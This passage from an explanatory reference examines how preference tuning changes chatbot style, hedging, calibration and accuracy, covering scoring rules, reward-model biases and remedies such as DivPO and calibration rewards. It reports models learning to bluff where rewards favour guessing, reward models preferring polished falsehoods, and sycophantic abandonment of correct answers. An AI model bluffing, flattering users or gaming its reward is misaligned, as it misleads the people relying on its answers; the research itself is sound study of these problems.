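p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9.

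The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave SimpleQA to two OpenAI models. The first three rows of the table show their results, and the other rows are calculated from them. F1, which Google uses for SimpleQA Verified, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

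| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not answered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| F1 | 23.4 | 20.9 |
| Score if an error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if an error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

On plain accuracy, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. It answered almost every question, which raised its share of right answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 56. Only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so abstaining had usually kept GPT-5-mini from giving a wrong answer.

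Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowered every model's score. GPT-5's, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated a one-point penalty for each error, the method raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

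The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the double check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question. A stated penalty is also artificial, since users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. The scoring has no category for an answer such as "I would guess Canberra", which is neither a plain claim nor an abstention.

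The argument applies to any reward for guessing, not only to preference tuning. Preference labels can create this incentive if raters treat "I don't know" as the worst possible answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that checkable rewards can create it too. They had models state their confidence and added a Brier score to the reward. This score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. Training with this reward improved accuracy and calibration.

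#### The prompt matters too

How often a model abstains also depends heavily on the prompt. In Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, an independent run of Google's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% when the prompt contained only the question. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong answers carried no penalty and that a guess was more useful than "I don't know". Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

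If a model's accuracy rises after preference tuning, it may only be guessing more often, with no gain in knowledge. Asking every question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to guess, would help distinguish extra guessing from extra knowledge. The prompt with the instruction gives a better measure of knowledge, and the plain prompt shows how the model handles uncertainty by default.

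### Long answers and missing facts

Most chatbot answers contain many claims, and it is unclear whether a model that does well on short questions also gets the facts right in long answers. FActScore (2023) splits a biography into separate claims and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) has a language model look up each claim with a search engine.

As with the generic answer about ibuprofen and paracetamol, every claim can be true and the answer still useless. The developers of SAFE therefore combined the share of true claims with a simple measure of coverage. If an answer contains S true claims and N false ones, and a reader would want about K, then

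share true = S/(S + N)

coverage = S/K, up to a maximum of 1

and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. These invented answers show how it works when K is 20.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Share true | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| Full and mostly right | 18 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Long and unreliable | 30 | 30 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

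The vague answer has the highest share of true claims but the lowest combined score. The long, unreliable answer still scores fairly well because coverage counts its true claims whether or not the reader needed them. Twenty trivial true claims would earn full coverage, and leaving out the warning about stomach ulcers would lower the score no more than leaving out a trivial detail. A large K also favours long answers.

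Checking answers against a list of the facts that a good answer must include is a better measure of coverage. The doctors who wrote HealthBench's marking criteria made roughly this kind of list for health questions. Writing such lists takes experts time, and each list has to suit the person asking.

Some tests measure style without scoring facts. AA-PersonalityBench, also from Artificial Analysis, has judges rate 30 personality traits and measures 21 other features of how a model communicates. Comparing those results with factual scores could show whether chattier models make more mistakes, but not whether the chattiness causes them.

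### A combined design

The following design is this reference's proposal, not an established method. It combines four comparisons that researchers have mostly made separately. All the numbers in it are invented.

#### Compare models before and after tuning

Researchers would train two copies of one SFT model on the same prompts and answer pairs, for the same number of steps. The first copy would use the real preference labels. The second, the control, would use labels that pick the preferred answer in each pair at random. Any consistent difference between the copies would then come from the information in the real labels. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

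Suppose accuracy is 60% after SFT, 57% in the control and 52% in the copy with real labels. Of the 8 points lost, 3 come from further training on this material and 5 from raters' preferences. Without the control, all 8 would be attributed to the preferences. The control matters because further training can lower accuracy by itself, as Shi and colleagues found when they trained models on unchanged replies and accuracy fell without any change of tone.

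Chaduvula and colleagues came close to this design in their tests of F-DPO, but had no version trained without a preference signal.

Random labels partly cancel one another out, so a control trained on them may change less than the copy trained on real preferences for that reason alone. A second control could be trained with supervised fine-tuning on one randomly chosen answer from each pair. If both controls lead to the same conclusion, it is safer to attribute the difference to the preferences.

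#### Cross true and false content with plain and polished style

The next comparison tests the reward model, LLM judge or group of people whose preferences shape the chatbot. Researchers write four answers to each question and collect a score for each answer.

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| False | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Being true adds 0.8 points to a plain answer's score and 0.7 to a polished one's, an average of 0.75. Polish adds 0.8 points to a true answer's score and 0.9 to a false one's, an average of 0.85. Style therefore affects the score slightly more than content does, and the polished false answer scores higher (1.1) than the plain true one (1.0).

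A test that used only pairs with matching styles would miss the problem, because this reward model scores the true answer higher in both columns. Comparing answers across styles, as RM-Bench's hard comparisons do, reveals it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means the polished falsehood would be preferred to the plain truth only 52.5% of the time, but training with β at 0.1 would multiply its odds against the plain truth by about 2.7.

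The effect on a chatbot depends on which answers it can write. If it knows the fact, training will favour the polished truth, which scores highest, so the chatbot's style changes without any loss of accuracy. If it doesn't know the fact, its realistic options are a polished falsehood and "I don't know", so researchers should score abstentions too. If an abstention scores 0.5, below the polished falsehood, the reward encourages bluffing even though it always scores a true answer above a false one in the same style.

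The figures 0.75 and 0.85 aren't fixed weights, because content would seem more important if the error were glaring and less important if it were subtle. A more informative test would give the same answers to several reward models and to people who have time to check them, then compare how much their scores depend on polish. If a language model does the polishing, researchers also need to confirm that the claims stay the same and to allow for its other changes, for instance by double rewriting.

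#### Change the asker's circumstances

For each question, an expert lists facts about the asker that should change the advice and some that shouldn't. For the ibuprofen question, "I have a stomach ulcer" should change the advice, and "I work in an office" shouldn't. Each version of the chatbot then answers with and without each fact. The graders compare the advice itself, since a chatbot can express sympathy about an ulcer and still recommend ibuprofen.

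| | Advice changes when it should | Advice changes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 80% | 10% |
| Tuned, case A | 50% | 10% |
| Tuned, case B | 80% | 45% |

In case A, preference tuning has made the chatbot less sensitive to context. In case B, the chatbot still takes the ulcer into account but also changes its advice for non-medical reasons. A test that included only relevant facts would score the case B chatbot as highly as the control.

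Malaviya and colleagues' *Contextualized Evaluations* shows how to generate such facts. An existing test, AA-Symmetry, covers something close to the second column. According to Artificial Analysis, it checks whether a model's decision stays the same when someone moves or rewords the options.

#### Compare hedges with accuracy

The last comparison sorts answers by whether they contain an epistemic hedge, not counting protective caveats, and measures how many in each group are right.

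| | Control: share of answers | Control: right | Tuned: share of answers | Tuned: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Hedged | 40% | 45% | 15% | 64% |

Both versions are right 69% of the time, so they would score the same on a factual benchmark. But the control's plain statements are much more likely to be right than its hedged ones, while in the tuned version the difference is very small. The tuned version's plain statements are wrong 30% of the time, compared with 15% for the control.

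### Reading the results

The table shows what each pattern would suggest. "After tuning" means compared with the control, since a change that also appears in the control isn't due to the preferences.

| Pattern after tuning | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Wording, layout or length changes, but the answers make the same claims and suit each asker as well as before | Stylistic distortion |
| More claims are false, even when graders see them as a plain list, and an instruction to guess doesn't restore accuracy | Factual error |
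| Accuracy is the same, but hedges no longer mark the doubtful answers, or the model guesses where it used to abstain | Miscalibration |
| Answers stay correct for a typical asker but change less often when the asker's circumstances require it | Context-flattening |
| The share of true claims rises while coverage of the necessary facts falls | Vagueness, not better accuracy |

Several of these can occur together. A chatbot that drops "most adults" from its advice about ibuprofen has removed a qualification and made a false claim. A chatbot that starts answering questions it used to decline may give more right answers and more wrong ones, so the third row can look like an improvement to anyone who counts only right answers.

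The diagnosis also depends on whether the problem appears in the reward model or in the chatbot trained on it. If the reward model scores polished falsehoods too highly but the chatbot makes no more errors than the control, the reward model is biased, but the bias hasn't yet added factual errors. If the chatbot's errors increase although the reward model passes the two-by-two test, the cause may be a feature that the test didn't vary, such as agreement with the user.

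### Weak points

#### Biased judges

A language model probably has to do most of the grading, and its bias toward certain styles can distort the factual scores. Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept wrong answers when they are long, even in mathematics. Suppose a grader misses 5% of errors in plain answers and 20% of errors in polished ones. If tuning changes a chatbot's answers from plain to polished but leaves it wrong 30% of the time, its reported error rate falls from 28.5% to 24%, and tuning appears to have improved its accuracy.

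Turning each answer into a plain list of claims before grading it should reduce this bias, and so should having people check a sample of answers in each style. But the model that makes the list may drop hedges or qualifications such as "most adults", so graders need the original wording to assess them.

#### Contaminated questions

A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without being more reliable in general. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes growing doubts about benchmarks in general.

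Karouzos and colleagues could measure the overlap for Olmo 3 because its training data is public. They searched its post-training data for sequences of 13 tokens that also appeared in their 15 test sets. The overlap was 2% or less in nine of the sets and between 7% and 30% in the other six, which included programming and mathematics tests.

Comparing scores on public and private questions can show whether leaked questions have distorted the results. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found almost the same net scores on both, with an average difference of 0.2 points, so leaks had probably not distorted the overall results. The control in the combined design also helps, because it is tuned on the same text. But if the base model has already memorised the answers, the control can't help, since all the versions may score too highly for any difference to show.

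#### Closed models

The first comparison requires the preference data and the model from before preference tuning, which developers of the leading commercial chatbots don't publish. Outsiders can still vary the asker's circumstances and compare hedging with accuracy, but the results will apply only to the finished product.

Comparing successive releases is a poor way to isolate the effect of preference-based fine-tuning, because developers change many things at once. A score may also reflect more than one model. Some entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard name a fallback, such as Claude Opus 4.8 for Claude Fable 5, which suggests that a second model answered some of the questions.

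Researchers can run the full design on open models such as Olmo 3, but these are smaller than the leading commercial models and may respond differently to the same training. Only the commercial developers can run the full design on their own models, and they could publish the differences between versions without releasing the models.

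## Can the style be repaired without new errors?

Developers can fix some style and hedging problems without making answers less accurate, but fixing one problem can cause new errors. A reward for honest confidence improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. A penalty on length made one model's answers shorter, but it also made more of them wrong. For most other remedies, the evidence about style is much better than the evidence about accuracy.

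### Penalizing one feature in the reward

Subtracting points for length, the obvious repair when reward models overrate long answers, can go wrong through a process that Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. An answer earns points for several features that tend to occur together. When one of them stops earning points, the chatbot can still raise its score through the others.

A length penalty would probably discourage hedging. Opening an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" makes it longer, and reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. Adding the penalty may therefore make answers more confident as well as shorter.

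To test this, researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ. The trained models then answered trivia questions, stated their confidence, and took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
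| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The repair would have looked successful if a developer had checked only length and MMLU.

However, the change in confidence was small. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from extra wrong answers. A shift from length to confidence doesn't fully explain these extra mistakes, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused them. The 41% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts.

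A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. The team examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy. When challenged, the model abandoned 58% of its correct answers with no penalty, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8.

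#### Why tests on fixed answers miss the problem

The proof that tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect such a swap uses a simple model. Suppose the reward is the sum of three features: length, confidence and true quality. In the starting model's answers, these follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which records how they vary together. If c lists the weight of each feature in the reward, the best solution of the RLHF objective moves their averages by

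Σc / β

Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of every feature correlated with length. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and β is 1, each average changes by the negative of that feature's correlation with length. The table shows the same correction applied to four starting models.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
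|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model and fixed test answers, so their test scores are identical. The outcomes differ because length is correlated with different things in each chatbot's own answers. Under the definition, any change in the second feature is a side effect, even a fall in confidence that a developer might welcome. In the real experiment confidence rose, as this model predicts if shorter answers tend to be more confident.

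A second proof shows that developers can tell the outcomes apart by training chatbots with and without the correction and measuring their answers. To do this, they need a good measure of true quality and a list of features to watch, but a bias could still move to a feature that isn't on the list.

#### Two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two existing corrections for length, using five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each question. One correction fits a curve relating reward to length across all the questions and subtracts it. It cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a chatbot's training compares answers to the same question, and the rewards for those answers still depended on length. After the correction, the four newer models gave higher scores to shorter answers on everyday requests, while all five gave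 higher scores to longer answers on grade-school math. Math accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one of the newer models and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four reward models.

The second correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activity. On everyday requests, it reduced all five reward models' length preference among answers to the same question, and four of them then picked better answers. Math accuracy hardly changed, except for a gain of 3.6 points with the oldest reward model. The result suggests that correcting one feature doesn't always cause harm, though three of the researchers who ran this comparison had also helped develop the correction.

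Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair, which retrained reward models on altered answers, has yet to face a similar test in a chatbot.

### Rewarding rarer answers

Factuality-aware preference tuning changes the training objective to favour true answers. Other changes aim at variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which uses the ordinary DPO rule but chooses the pairs differently. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. DivPO then uses the rarest high-scoring answer as the chosen one and the most common low-scoring answer as the rejected one. This works against typicality bias because an unusual answer can be chosen if it scores high enough.

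In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job, in a fixed format. The original model used the name Astrid more than a tenth of the time. The table compares the original model with versions that generated new answers throughout training. Variety is the number of different names as a share of valid outputs, averaged with the same figures for birthplaces and jobs.

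| | Variety | Valid outputs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24% | 46% | 0.141 |
| Ordinary DPO | 9% | 100% | 0.139 |
| DivPO | 54% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The gains were smaller for stories. The tuned model chose five keywords for each title, and the original Llama model wrote a one-paragraph story from them. With a strict quality threshold, stories based on DivPO keywords contained 4% more distinct words than those based on ordinary DPO keywords, and their quality score was about 1% lower. With the loosest threshold, they contained 30% more distinct words, but their quality score was 7% lower.

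A reward model supplied the quality scores, and neither task has right answers, so these results don't show how DivPO affects accuracy. It could make answers to factual questions less accurate. Suppose a model usually names Canberra as Australia's capital and occasionally names Sydney, and the reward model scores both answers highly. DivPO would then train the chatbot to name Sydney more often. The method therefore seems best suited to open-ended requests.

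*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several related methods, including one that rewards novelty and surprise directly. Liu points out that researchers still need to test whether DivPO and similar methods make repeated answers to factual questions varied enough to reveal uncertainty.

### Rewarding honest confidence

The calibration reward that Damani and colleagues added to RLVR makes honesty the best policy. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

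c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p of being right, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the average reward. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At p = 0.6, a model that states 60% gets an average reward of 0.36, while one that states 100% gets 0.20. When the stated confidence matches the true chance, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

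The logarithmic score is also a proper rule that favours honest confidence, but it would not work here because its penalties have no upper limit. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would receive an average reward of 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19. It could get 0 instead by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

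They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and left out some of the necessary paragraphs so that uncertainty was often justified. The table compares this reward with one that checks only whether the answer is right.

| Tests | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question | Right or wrong only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
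| Same kind of question | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests | Right or wrong only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other tests | With Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward made the model's confidence much more informative and left accuracy about the same. Calibration error was still large on unfamiliar tests. In a separate experiment on mathematics, a short round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning gave the best calibration but significantly lowered accuracy on other subjects, perhaps because it erased some of what the model had learned earlier.

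The method needs questions with checkable answers, so developers can't apply it directly to stories or personal advice. It also trains the model to state a number, which doesn't guarantee that the wording of its answer will match that number.

### Training on human-written answers

Many chatbots learn from examples that other chatbots wrote, so training on people's writing might restore some variety. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, tested this with math problems from a school curriculum and 61 experienced teachers' comments on students' essays. They trained two small assistants, from the Llama and Qwen families, in two ways: SFT on the human texts, and DPO with a human text as the chosen answer and a model's text as the rejected one.

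The average similarity in meaning between outputs fell by 21% after SFT and 16% after DPO, but the outputs were still 30% and 38% more alike, respectively, than the human texts. The problems also required students to do much the same things as before. In 96% of them, students had to compute a value or construct something, such as a graph. Very few required students to analyse an argument or connect ideas.

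Training also made some of the output less reliable. After DPO, only 76% of Llama's math problems were solvable. After SFT, only 75% of the two models' essay comments met the standards for accuracy and relevance. These comments used a smaller vocabulary than the teachers' and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. The models had learned from the teachers to ask questions but did so too often, in 41.5% of comments compared with 27% in the training data. Many of their questions were stock ones, such as "Why is this relevant?"

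DPO did little to improve the essay comments because the teachers' style was so easy to distinguish from the models'. The model being trained could separate the chosen comments from the rejected ones by style almost immediately, without learning what made the feedback useful.

Other data may give better results. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that SFT can bring a model's variety closer to the human level, whether it starts too low or too high. The teaching study used small models and at most a few thousand examples. Its human texts were fairly routine, and about half of the math problems required a computation.

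### Steering style inside the model

Developers can also edit a finished model's weights. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, gave models 10,000 instructions twice, once plainly and once with a request for a style such as "concise" or "poetic". The average difference in internal activity gave them a direction, r, for that style. They then changed the weight matrices W that feed the model's main internal stream:

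W′ = W ± α r rᵀ W

Here r has length 1, and r rᵀ W is the part of the matrix's output that points along r. Adding it strengthens the style and subtracting it weakens the style, with α setting the size of the change.

Averaged over eight styles, 95% of the edited Llama 3 model's answers had the intended style, compared with 82% after DPO. GPT-4 rated the quality of the edited model's answers 7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the original model's. Written instructions did better than editing on both measures, with 99% of answers in the right style and a quality rating of 7.62. Xu and Sheng say that editing produced styles more consistently than written instructions did, but this was true only for mixtures of two styles.

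The quality rating can't show whether the edited answers contained more false claims or were just more poorly written. The edit also pushes every answer in the same direction, so it might remove a habit such as excessive cheerfulness but probably wouldn't bring back ideas the model has stopped producing.

### Rewriting hedges to match confidence

Another approach leaves the model alone and edits its answers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this in four steps:

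1. Estimate the model's confidence. In the most successful version, the model answers 20 times, and the share of answers with the most common meaning serves as the estimate.
2. Correct the estimate using questions with known answers. If answers with 90% agreement are right only 60% of the time, 90% becomes 60%.
3. Look up hedging phrases that convey about that much confidence to readers.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with those phrases.

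Across five open models, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the test. Three language models judged how confident each answer sounded, in place of readers. Yeh and colleagues also checked automatically that the rewritten answers kept their meaning. That is less direct than grading the answers again, and the main results don't include the rewritten answers' accuracy.

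Rewriting can't express uncertainty that the first step fails to detect. When a model gives the same answer every time, as Liu's often did, the correction assigns that answer the same confidence whether it is true or false, so true and false answers get similar hedges.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling is a prompt that asks for several possible answers and the probability of each. A tuned model asked for one joke tends to give its most typical one, but even a typical list of twenty jokes has to contain some variety. According to Liu, the original study found that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

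The benefits were smaller in later tests. Tan and colleagues tried Verbalized Sampling and a prompt that asked for 20 diverse answers. On average, these reduced similarity in meaning by 28% for two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and by 12% for open models. Computation problems fell from 81% to 64% of the math problems, still well above the 49% in the human set. For the two leading models, 25% to 51% of the increase in wording variety on math problems came from changes to names, numbers and other surface details.

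Asking for probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a plain request for all the answers at once with one that also asked for probabilities. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o's coverage of the possible answers was 93% with the plain request and 87% when probabilities were also requested. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

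These comparisons measured variety but not the effect on factual accuracy. Tan and colleagues removed unacceptable outputs before measuring variety. If a question has only one right answer, at least 19 answers in a list of 20 different ones must be wrong, and the user has only the model's stated probabilities to choose between them.

Prompting also leaves the model's learned probabilities unchanged, so the next person to ask an ordinary question gets the usual answer. Sampling more randomly doesn't solve this either. When Liu raised the temperature from 1 to 1.5, the share of questions on which all ten answers matched fell only from 40% to 38%.

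### Comparing the costs

| Remedy | Who can use it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the reward | Developers with a reward model | Training and testing extra chatbots to look for side effects |
| DivPO | Anyone able to train the model | Generating and scoring many answers per prompt |
| Calibration reward | Anyone able to train the model | Collecting questions with checkable answers |
| Human-written examples | Anyone able to train the model | Paying skilled writers |
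| Steering | Anyone with the model's weights | Finding a direction and strength for each style |
| Rewriting hedges | Anyone able to sample the model repeatedly | Up to 20 answers and a rewrite for every question |
| Verbalized Sampling | Any user | A longer reply, and the work of choosing from it |

The first five methods change the model itself, so most of the developer's work happens once and every user gets the result, including any new errors. Rewriting and prompting add work each time they are used, but they are easy to switch off for questions where they don't help.

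Combining remedies can recover some of the lost quality. When Xu and Sheng followed their edit with DPO, GPT-4's rating of the answers rose from 7.13 to 7.95, slightly above its rating of the original model's answers, and 96% of the answers kept the intended style.
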